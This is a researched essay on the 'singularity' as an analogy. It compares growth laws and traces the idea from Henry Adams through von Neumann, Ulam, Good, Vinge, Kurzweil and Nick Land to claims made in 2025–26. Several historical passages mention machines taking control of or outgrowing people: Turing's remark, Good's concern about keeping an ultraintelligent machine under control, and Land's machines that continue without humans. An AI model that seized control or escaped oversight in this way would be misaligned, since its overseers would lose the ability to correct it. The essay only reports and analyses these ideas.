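# The singularity as an analogy: fast-growing capability and the breakdown of institutions

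## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and what a singularity is

Since the 1950s, writers on technology and society have argued that human capability is growing faster and faster and is heading for a point, which they call a singularity, where existing institutions such as states, courts and currencies cannot continue as they are.

Capability means what a society or a machine can do, measured by a quantity such as economic output, the explosive yield of a weapon, or the length of task that a computer program can complete. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined or stops behaving as it does nearby. The analogy combines a claim about how capability grows with a claim that institutions break down, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Much of the disagreement about growth comes from writers having different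 growth laws in mind. There are three, and they look alike for a good while.

### Three growth laws

Write N for the quantity, t for time in years and dN/dt for the speed at which N changes. The exponential law is

dN/dt = aN, with the solution N(t) = N₀eᵃᵗ

where N₀ is the starting value and e is a constant, about 2.718. Each year's gain is proportional to what is already there, so the percentage rate never changes. A savings account at fixed interest grows in this way. So does a population, on Thomas Malthus's assumption that the gap between the birth rate and the death rate stays constant.

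The hyperbolic law is

dN/dt = bN², with the solution N(t) = N₀/(1 − bN₀t)

Dividing the equation by N gives a percentage growth rate of bN, which is proportional to N. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) uses this property to distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth can arise when two quantities each speed up the other's growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) starts from a pair of equations in which knowledge and technology raise the growth rate of population, while a larger population adds faster to knowledge and technology. The population growth rate is then a constant plus a term proportional to N, and the second term dominates once N is large.

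Pierre-François Verhulst argued that growth must slow as resources run out, and his logistic law has a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), with the solution N(t) = K/(1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e⁻ʳᵗ)

While N is much smaller than K, the bracket in the equation is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches the ceiling K, growth slows towards zero. Multiplied out, Verhulst's law is exponential growth minus a squared term. Yakovenko's law adds a squared term instead. The sign of that term determines whether the curve levels off or runs to infinity, but while N is small, the term may be too small to detect, whether it is positive or negative.

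Suppose that all three curves start at 100 and at first grow continuously at 7% a year, and that the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the exponential is at 142, the hyperbolic at 154 and the logistic at 141. The curves would be hard to tell apart with rough data, but their doubling times differ.

| Years needed to go from | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
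|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 10.4 |
| 200 to 400 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| 400 to 800 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 23.0 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 9.9 | 0.9 | never |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 9.9 | 0.4 | never |

In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 7.14 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14.29 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The quantity reaches 5,000 after 14 years and about 520,000 one day before the end. At 14.29 years the formula divides by zero, and this date is the finite-time singularity. After it the formula gives meaningless values, such as minus 2,000 at 15 years. Exponential growth also eventually passes any given number, but its value is finite on every date.

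Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N against time, a simple check that is common in physics but apparently unused in demography. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the singular date. On a hyperbola, the time remaining until that date equals one divided by the current growth rate, so 7% annual growth means 1/0.07, or 14.29, years to go. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960.

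### What the doubling-time test can show

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that a literal singularity in machine intelligence needs doubling times that keep shrinking and eventually reach zero. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that. His example of remarkable growth was Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, which had held for roughly fifty years, or 33 doublings. But a constant doubling time gives exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity. In a follow-up post on the same blog, he added that a savings account paying 1% also grows exponentially, and nobody expects it to produce a "wealth explosion".

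Felten went further and wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. That claim was too strong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the growth rate of world population had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano accepted that growth rates cannot rise forever, so the two disagreed more about how high a rate can climb before something stops it than about whether growth can literally become infinite.

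Shrinking doubling times are necessary for a singularity but not sufficient. If successive doublings took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the times would shrink towards zero but their sum would grow without limit, so there would be no singular date. An exponential of an exponential also outgrows every ordinary exponential without ever becoming infinite. In practice, such a curve is hard to tell from a truly singular one. Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, in *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, studied runaway price rises that earlier researchers had described with an exponential of an exponential. They fitted a singular formula instead, and explained that the two formulas are essentially indistinguishable until very close to the critical date.

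The predicted date of a singularity depends heavily on how much faster than exponential the growth is. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives the general law, dN/dt = rN¹⁺ᵟ, in which any δ above zero leads to a singularity at a date that also depends on the starting value. With initial growth of 7% a year, the singularity is 14.3 years away if δ = 1 (the hyperbolic case above), 143 years away if δ = 0.1, and more than 1,400 years away if δ = 0.01. A short, noisy series will rarely determine δ precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so a good fit to faster-than-exponential growth does not by itself give a reliable date.

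Sornette and colleagues note that a true finite-time singularity is impossible if time moves in steps, because the doubling time cannot fall below one step. If the hyperbolic example grows once a year instead of continuously, it reaches about 1,030 after fifteen years, when the continuous formula has already broken down. After twenty years it reaches about 20 million, which is still finite. Any real process with a shortest possible cycle, such as a human generation or the time it takes to build a factory, has a limit of this kind.

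### The knee of the curve

An exponential curve has no "knee" where slow growth suddenly turns steep. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) makes this point in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that exponential growth turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". Popular accounts often describe it in the same way. But if a quantity grows exponentially at rate a, any period of s years multiplies it by the same number, eᵃˢ. The curve from year 50 to year 100 therefore has exactly the same shape as the curve from year 0 to year 50, with different figures on the vertical axis.

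The apparent bend in an exponential curve depends on the range the chart covers. On a square chart whose vertical axis runs from zero to the final value, the knee can be defined as the point where the curve rises at 45 degrees. For the 7% exponential, the knee falls in year 32 on a 50-year chart, year 72 on a 100-year chart and year 162 on a 200-year chart. Year 50 is the highest point on the first chart, but it is only 3% of the way up the second, where the curve still looks flat. A reader named Kevin Kenny made much the same point in a comment on Felten's post, saying that an exponential looks the same from every point on it. He added that many natural processes that look exponential are logistic, and that it is almost impossible to predict when growth will start to slow until that point is close.

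In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded that a singularity inferred from an exponential curve will always seem to be about now. One of his examples is a chart on which major events in the history of life and technology form a straight line running down to the present. He argued that someone drawing that chart in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly calls the pattern exponential, which is not quite right, since the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time before the present, and that makes a hyperbola. His objection still holds, because whoever draws the chart sets the zero of the time axis at the present and so chooses where the hyperbola ends.

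An exponential can still cross a threshold that matters, as when the cost of running a machine drops below a worker's wage, but that threshold depends on wages and can't be found from the curve alone. A hyperbola does have one special date, the singularity. Yakovenko describes this as a difference in symmetry, since no moment on an exponential is unique, while every moment on a hyperbola lies at a definite distance from the singularity. Even so, a hyperbola has no sudden take-off, because its growth rate rises smoothly throughout.

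### Four technical meanings

Mathematicians call the singularity of hyperbolic growth a pole. A function grows without limit as it approaches a pole from either side, but the growth is orderly enough that multiplying 1/(T − t) by (T − t) removes the infinity. Anyone who knows the function on one side of a pole can work out exactly how it behaves near the pole.

An essential singularity is a much more erratic kind, defined in complex analysis, the study of functions of numbers that have a real and an imaginary part. The standard example is exp(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches zero, the function goes to infinity through positive numbers, goes to zero through negative numbers, and keeps circling along the imaginary axis without reaching a limit. Multiplying the function by a power of z, however high, does not remove the singularity. In any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small,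 a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. The distinction matters here because the mathematician John von Neumann is reported to have used the phrase "essential singularity" of human history. The ordinary exponential eᵃᵗ does have an essential singularity, but it lies at infinity and not at any date.

In the physics of gravity, "singularity" refers to a failure of spacetime itself. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) reports that physicists have no agreed strict definition, but that the most widely accepted criterion is the existence of paths that stop, so that an observer following one would "run out of world" after a finite time. The singularity of a black hole lies inside an event horizon, a surface from within which no light can reach the outside. The horizon is separate from the singularity, and conditions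 at the horizon need not be extreme. For example, a ball of water at ordinary density with the mass of a couple of hundred million suns would lie within its own event horizon.

Writers who describe the singularity as a date beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs are describing an event horizon but calling it a singularity. Felten describes the popular notion as "a cultural event horizon", and Kelly's account of the term's origin conflates the two. Such a prediction horizon is a limit on what people can know, and it could exist where growth is only exponential or where nothing is growing.

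The physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave "singular point" a different meaning in his 1873 essay on determinism and free will. He called a system unstable when an infinitely small difference in its present state can make a finite difference to its later state within a finite time. At a singular point, a cause too small to take into account can have results of the greatest importance. His examples were a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". No quantity goes to infinity in these cases, and none need have been accelerating beforehand. Maxwell also thought that singular points are isolated and make up no appreciable part of ordinary life, so one can often predict human conduct, especially that of crowds. A society might therefore reach a singular point after a century of slow growth, or grow very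 fast for decades without reaching one.

### When a formula gives infinity

When a theory predicts an infinity, physicists rarely take it literally. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, an essay on the Institute for Advanced Study's website, gives the example of the first model of the atom with a nucleus, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculations showed that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, with the attraction becoming infinite as the distance fell to zero. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over several decades they built quantum theory. Hut likewise regards the singularity inside a black hole as shorthand for a core that a better theory will describe, and he says the same of predicted technological singularities. His objection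 to extrapolation holds, although Moore's law is a weak example of it because exponential growth never reaches infinity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reading of black holes as common but notes that some physicists and philosophers accept what general relativity implies and regard singularities as possible features of the world. Their case rests on a well-tested theory of spacetime. There is no comparable reason to trust, near its singular date, a growth formula fitted to a few dozen data points.

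A result from September 2026 shows how an infinity can belong to equations rather than to the thing they describe. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by the company's AI system, that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The fluid starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without bound while its total energy stays finite. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, so following it past the breakdown would require tracking its individual particles. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accordingly reports no immediate practical consequences, and Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, writes that aircraft design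 and weather forecasting are unaffected.

If a hyperbola fits a century of growth data and reaches infinity in a given year, it is reasonable to infer that it will stop fitting before that year. Growth might then slow gradually, halt, reverse or follow some other law. The formula cannot predict which, because it will have already failed, and it gives no reason to expect a social catastrophe on that date.

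### Institutions, lag and collapse

The growth laws contain no term for institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that people rely on, such as a court, a state, a university or a currency. Lag is the delay between a change in capability and the matching change in institutions. Suppose a country's rules always suit the capability of ten years earlier. Under exponential growth of 7% a year, capability is always about twice what the rules were made for. In the hyperbolic example, it is 3.3 times as much after ten years and 36 times after fourteen. The shape of the curve therefore affects whether the mismatch stays constant or grows. Only by studying courts and parliaments can one learn whether they can function with a mismatch of either size.

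Collapse is the rapid loss of an institution's function with no working replacement. Hyperinflation shows why the definition has to mention a replacement. Prices are not a capability, but they can follow a singular curve while an institution fails. In the model of Sornette and colleagues, people who see prices jump expect still larger jumps and raise their own prices, so the growth rate itself rises faster and faster. The formula fits the German inflation of 1920 to 1923 well. Sornette and colleagues expect such episodes to end somewhat before the singular date, because governments and central banks have to act. Germany introduced a new currency in November 1923. The old mark had stopped working as money, but Germans had a working replacement within weeks, so the episode does not count as a collapse under this definition.

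## How the word came to be applied to history and society

The American historian Henry Adams was calculating dates for the end of accelerating progress half a century before the word "singularity" came into the discussion. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he chose coal as a measure of society's progress. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. An Atlantic steamer in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which was accurate enough for his purposes.

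A ten-year doubling time is exponential growth at about 7% a year. Adams had no figures from before 1820, so he proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and suggested carrying the same rate back to 1400. He then offered a "formula of squares", in which the force acting on society in each century is the square of the force in the century before. Repeated squaring gives an exponential of an exponential, so neither this formula nor the steady doubling leads to a singularity. Adams wrote that any other formula would do as well, but that this one was simple and convenient.

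He expected the strain to fall on the mind. Airships and wireless telegraphy might require "the reconstruction of society", and one more generation of such acceleration would require "a new social mind". But he left open whether a rupture would come. If the mind behaved like an explosive, it would soon recover its equilibrium, and if it behaved like a vegetable, it would reach the limits of its growth, roughly as in a logistic curve.

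### Adams's square roots

Adams gave specific dates in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to the physicist Willard Gibbs's work on phases of matter, such as ice, water and steam. A substance changes phase at a critical point, and Adams proposed treating human thought as a substance that does the same.

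His first model was the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun at increasing speed, swung round it in a few hours and flew back the way it had come. He gave it up because, on the comet's curve, humanity would already have passed its fastest point and be slowing down, and because the comet accelerated far too gently. By his estimate, the force at society's disposal had doubled ten times in the nineteenth century, a thousandfold increase. He turned instead to a law of squares that he took from electricity, and gave successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296. On his chart, the rise to the next value, 1,679,616, would be almost vertical.

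Adams reasoned that if the speed of thought is squared from one phase to the next, each phase should last the square root of the previous one's length in years. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600, the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, to 1900, when the discovery of radium was upsetting physics. That is 300 years, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would follow, and in 1921 thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities".

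The result depends on when the Mechanical Phase ended, and Adams was unsure about that. He also considered letting it run for another century, and he thought that a physicist might prefer to close it in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use. His rule gives these dates:

| Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase lasts | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase lasts | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
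| 1600–1870 | 16.4 years | 1886 | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 17.3 years | 1917 | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600–2000 | 20 years | 2020 | 4.5 years | 2024 |

Adams gave the dates 1917 and 1921, or "about 2025" if the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer. He called the effect of the extra century negligible. The century lengthens the last phase by only a few months, but it moves the final date by more than a hundred years. He did not work out the case of 1870, which would have put the limit of thought eighteen years before he wrote about it.

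A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. The whole series ends in 1905 if counted in months and in 2205 if counted in centuries. The square roots in years also always stay slightly above one. After the phase of four years would come phases of about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, so the total would grow without limit. The series stops in 1921 only because Adams had no more phases to add, since he had decided that nothing more subtle than pure thought could follow the ether. His calculation therefore contains no finite-time singularity, although it is often treated as an early singularity.

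Adams wrote little about institutions in the essay on phases. He wrote that society had passed through its earlier phases without quite noticing, "except in slow social and political revolutions", so that politics changed some time after thought did. He left open what would follow 1921. It might be a long stationary period, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill had expected, or, if people gained control of cosmic forces, a change as surprising as that from water to steam. *Is energy the god of progress?*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, presents a gloomier Adams, who thought Atlantic civilisation risked falling as Rome had, by using too much energy too quickly, but the essay on phases contains no forecast that definite.

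### Von Neumann on states that are too small

By the 1950s the concern had moved from the mind to the state. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had helped to design nuclear weapons and computers, was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) for the magazine *Fortune*. The essay described a crisis that came from the relation of technology to geography and political organisation, rather than from accident or human error.

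Von Neumann argued that since the eighteenth century, cheaper energy, better control of machines and faster communications had sped up large operations, while human reaction times and habits had hardly changed. Companies, armies and governments had therefore used the extra speed mainly to extend their operations over larger areas, rather than to do the same things in less time. This expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created as long as there was new territory to spread into and more of the world to integrate politically. But the size of the earth limited how far it could go. Von Neumann thought that this limit was close, and that technology was coming into "total conflict" with the geographical and political units that people still took for granted.

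Von Neumann gave a few paragraphs to nuclear weapons, but he saw them as only the climax of a trend that had already made the countries of western Europe too small to defend themselves by 1940. He was at least as interested in climate control, which he expected within a few decades. Measures taken in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, and he thought this would merge the affairs of every nation more thoroughly than the threat of war had. Nobody controls the climate this way today, and energy has not become as free as air, which he also thought possible. His argument still holds, because it requires only some technology whose effects cross every border. Burning coal and oil was already an example, since he thought the carbon dioxide it released might have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

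In the essay, von Neumann wrote that technology was still accelerating, but the danger he described comes from the earth's finite surface. Steady growth would reach the same limit later. The essay contains no growth formula, and its argument about crossing a threshold does not require growth to be hyperbolic.

Acceleration matters more to his view of the remedy. He rejected banning dangerous technologies because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for long, and because a ban would have to hold worldwide. Any authority strong enough to enforce it would be a sign that countries had already settled their differences. He recommended patience, flexibility and a long series of small correct decisions, and he expected people to need new political forms. He did not know whether they could develop them "with the necessary speed". His most hopeful answer was that the human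 species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

### The sentence in Ulam's obituary

John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote his obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in "the mode of human life". He wrote that humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

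That is all the evidence, and it is weaker than its fame suggests. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not identify who used the word. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence, about a fear that humanity might lose interest in science, but used none in the sentence about the singularity. Ulam sent a first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, explaining that he had written it in haste, and it already contained the sentence in its final form (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The draft rules out a late editorial change but does not show whose phrase it was.

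The word may have been Ulam's. Two paragraphs later he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". This method in complex analysis extends a function beyond the region where it is known, but cannot extend it to a singularity. So Ulam was drawing on the same branch of mathematics when writing in his own voice. But von Neumann knew that mathematics at least as well, and after 25 years of such conversations the two friends may not have kept track of who said what.

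Von Neumann's remark was more likely about institutions than about machine minds, though a single sentence written by another man is not enough to be sure. The sentence does not mention machines that think. The 1955 essay, the best guide to von Neumann's thinking in those years, treats automation as a matter of industrial control and planning, and the crisis it describes is political. The institutional reading also fits the qualification "as we know them", since he expected new political forms and not the end of politics. However, he spent much of his last decade on the theory of automata and the working of the nervous system, and "human affairs" covers more than states and courts.

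Ulam also wrote in the obituary that von Neumann's predictions before and during the Second World War had been remarkably accurate, but that afterwards he wrongly thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of history was too exclusively rational.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might overtake people was already circulating. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a way this could happen quickly.

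Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, that of the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At this stage there would be an "explosive development in science", meaning development far faster than any science had yet seen. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

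Good considered the effects on society more concretely than many later writers. He thought the machines would cure diseases and so cause overpopulation, and that their robots would put people out of work. The machines would therefore have to give political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence created. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. In his account, political institutions would survive the intelligence explosion and get better advice because of it.

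Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its famous form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not call this a singularity or present it as a disaster. His paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

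An account in Gizmodo calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". If the first machine can be built, the argument establishes a feedback loop, but not how fast the loop runs. Suppose that each machine designs a successor twice as capable. If every design takes a year, capability grows exponentially. If a machine that is twice as capable also works twice as fast, the designs take a year, half a year, a quarter and so on, and capability in the formula becomes infinite after two years. If improvements get harder to find, each design may take longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential. Good's argument is compatible with all three cases. In 1962 he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

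### Vinge takes the word

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence. He later said that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest quotation under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction comes from an article he wrote for Omni magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the course of history would then become impenetrable, like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

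Vinge took this singularity from physics, not from a growth curve. It is impenetrable because no one can predict what lies beyond it, and novelists were the first to meet that limit. Vinge complained that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, a writer needed "a nuclear war in between" so that the world would remain intelligible. In 1983, then, Vinge thought the collapse of civilisation would postpone the singularity.

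Ten years later he gave the idea its standard statement in a talk at a NASA symposium. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He listed artificial intelligence as one route, along with large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

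Vinge expected a sharp break because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by testing animals in the real world, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such experiments even faster to open a gap between themselves and people as wide as the one between people and animals, and to create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". He called the result an "exponential runaway", though shrinking intervals between generations point to hyperbolic growth.

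Vinge had read Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. He wrote that von Neumann had used the term but seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", not superhuman intellect. (Ulam's sentence is less clear that the word was von Neumann's.) Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential, because without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He set that case aside, though his phrase is a fair description of a society whose institutions lag behind its capability.

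In the 1993 paper, institutions appear mostly as failing to stop the singularity. Vinge argued that even if every government feared it, competition would keep the work going, because any country that banned an advance in automation would ensure that someone else got it first. He foresaw true technological unemployment before the singularity. Among the possible results he listed human extinction, and he repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. He was not certain that any of this would happen. Hardware might level off because nobody could automate the design work, and people would then remember the period as a golden age and an end of progress.

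The older sense still appeared in 1989, in a story by Marc Stiegler quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. A character credits the idea to Vinge but defines the singularity as a time when change comes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". This definition does not require a superhuman machine, and von Neumann might have recognised it.

### Kurzweil's exponential and the year 2045

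In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil based his case for the singularity on what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that in any evolutionary process, biological or technological, each stage produces tools that help to create the next, so progress speeds up. He drew trend lines for computing, genetic sequencing and other technologies, and estimated that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

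Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, but he put the singularity in 2045, based on how much computing power money would buy by then. He estimated that one brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and rounded the human population to 10¹⁰, which gives 10²⁶ for all human brains together. On his trend, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars a year, which he thought a plausible level of spending, would buy a billion times as much. He judged that this would be a profound enough change to call the singularity.

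The date depends on setting the threshold at a billion. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold of a million would bring the singularity forward by ten years, to 2035, and nothing about the curve makes one number a better choice than the other. Kurzweil thought the rate of exponential growth was itself rising. He accepted that growth would remain mathematically finite, but expected it to be so extreme that it would seem to tear the fabric of human history.

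Kurzweil described a transformation in which people would merge with their machines, and he was cheerful about it. His account includes very little about the breakdown of institutions. Popular usage simplified the idea further. In 2011 a New Yorker writer, also quoted in the dictionary, explained Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as human intelligence. Kurzweil himself had placed that event in 2029, sixteen years before the singularity.

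### Land's meltdown

In the 1990s, by contrast, the English philosopher Nick Land put social breakdown at the centre of his account of the singularity. Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he gave a talk called "Meltdown" in the spring of 1994, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. The text is written like cyberpunk fiction, with few facts and many invented words. It opens with the claim that a "technocapital singularity" has captured the earth.

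Land argued in *Meltdown*, roughly, that Renaissance methods of calculation and ocean navigation combined with trade in about 1500 to form a loop. In his account, markets reward technology that makes production and exchange more efficient, and this technology enlarges the markets, which then reward further improvements. Nobody controls the loop. Customs, laws, families and states hold it back, so it tends to dissolve them. Governments respond with policing, planning and protectionism, but these fail, and the resulting disorder speeds up the process. Eventually markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" and the loop can continue without people. Land concluded that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

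Here the combined power of markets and machines grows while social order in general breaks down. The breakdown also speeds the growth, because each institution that dissolves is one fewer obstacle. In von Neumann's essay, by contrast, technology creates the danger that political units will fail, but their failure does not make technology advance any faster.

Land gave a series of dates for successive thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps halve each time, from 256 years down to 1. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps add up to one more year, and the series converges on 2012. Land called the curve logistic, but halving gaps belong to a hyperbola, and his series has a finite-time singularity, unlike Adams's square roots. But he attached no measured quantity to the dates, and since the gaps are exact powers of two, he evidently got them by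 arithmetic rather than from the historical record. States, courts and currencies were still working in most of the world after 2012.

Land's historical evidence is a list of political orders that the process is supposed to have destroyed, including the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's trade blockade of Britain, the Third Reich and the Soviet bloc. All of them fell, but several were brought down in war by other states that came out stronger, which counts against the claim that markets and machines dissolve states. Land also imagined a Los Angeles where the government is collapsing and private security companies do much of the policing, but he had little to say about who would enforce the contracts on which markets depend. If breakdown damages markets, it should slow the process that caused it.

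Perhaps the text should not be judged as a forecast, but it has had influential readers. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona describes how a vision that once seemed like fringe raving found a following among technology billionaires and far-right thinkers.

### How breakdown became a consequence

In Ulam's sentence, the breakdown makes the point a singularity. If human affairs carried on much as before, there would have been no singularity, however fast technology had advanced. Vinge defined the singularity by its cause, the creation of an intelligence greater than human, and predicted that the end of the human era would follow. Kurzweil defined it by an amount of computing. Under either definition, someone could accept that the singularity had happened and still dispute what it had done to governments, money or the law. Land, however, kept the breakdown as part of the process itself.

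The change affected what counts as evidence. One would test the claim in Ulam's obituary by checking whether states and other institutions still functioned, but Vinge's or Kurzweil's by examining machines. Much of the argument since 1993 has been about hardware trends and what computer programs can do. A society could lose its courts and its currency without building any superhuman machines, and Good thought that a society with such machines might be better governed than before. People who announced in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had begun therefore did not have to name an institution that had failed.

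## What people claim when they say the singularity has begun

Between June 2025 and October 2026, founders and chief executives of several technology companies said publicly that the singularity had begun. Few of them defined the term, and their definitions differ. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided talk of the singularity into three schools of thought, which help to clarify these claims.

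### Four senses of the word

Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the school of accelerating change, where he placed Ray Kurzweil, is that technology feeds on itself, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely.

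The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky credited to Vernor Vinge, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong form, the prediction horizon, holds that the future will become completely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky compared this to chess, where only someone who played as well as the computer Deep Blue could predict its moves.

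Yudkowsky belonged to the third school, as did I. J. Good. Its core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until machines are far more intelligent than people.

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky thought the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the event horizon school, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, which expects progress to run much faster than Moore's law by then. Those two schools also conflict with each other, since a rapid rise to superintelligence is itself a prediction about the period that the event horizon school considers unpredictable.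 Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste".

He also listed a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", only to dismiss it. This was the vague idea that some nerds expect something huge to happen, which he thought people picked up from second-hand accounts. He left out the older sense from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, the breakdown of existing institutions, which is a definite claim and does not depend on the other three.

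| Sense | What has begun | What would show this false |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Broad measures of capability are growing faster than before | Their growth rates stay flat or fall over the following years |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasts of what comes next are worthless | Forecasts turn out about as accurate as they used to be |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines are improving machines in a loop that speeds up | Machines do most of the research, but each improvement takes as long as the last, or longer |
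| Institutional breakdown | Particular courts, states or currencies can no longer do their work | Those institutions go on doing it |

The claim that a prediction horizon has arrived makes sense only if forecasts used to work better, so bad forecasts alone would not confirm it. In *Googling the Future*, a paper on Kurzweil, Horner argues that forecasting has deeper problems than poor technique and thin evidence, and that profound scepticism is the only rational response to futurism. If he is right, people have always lived at a prediction horizon, and nobody can claim that one has just arrived.

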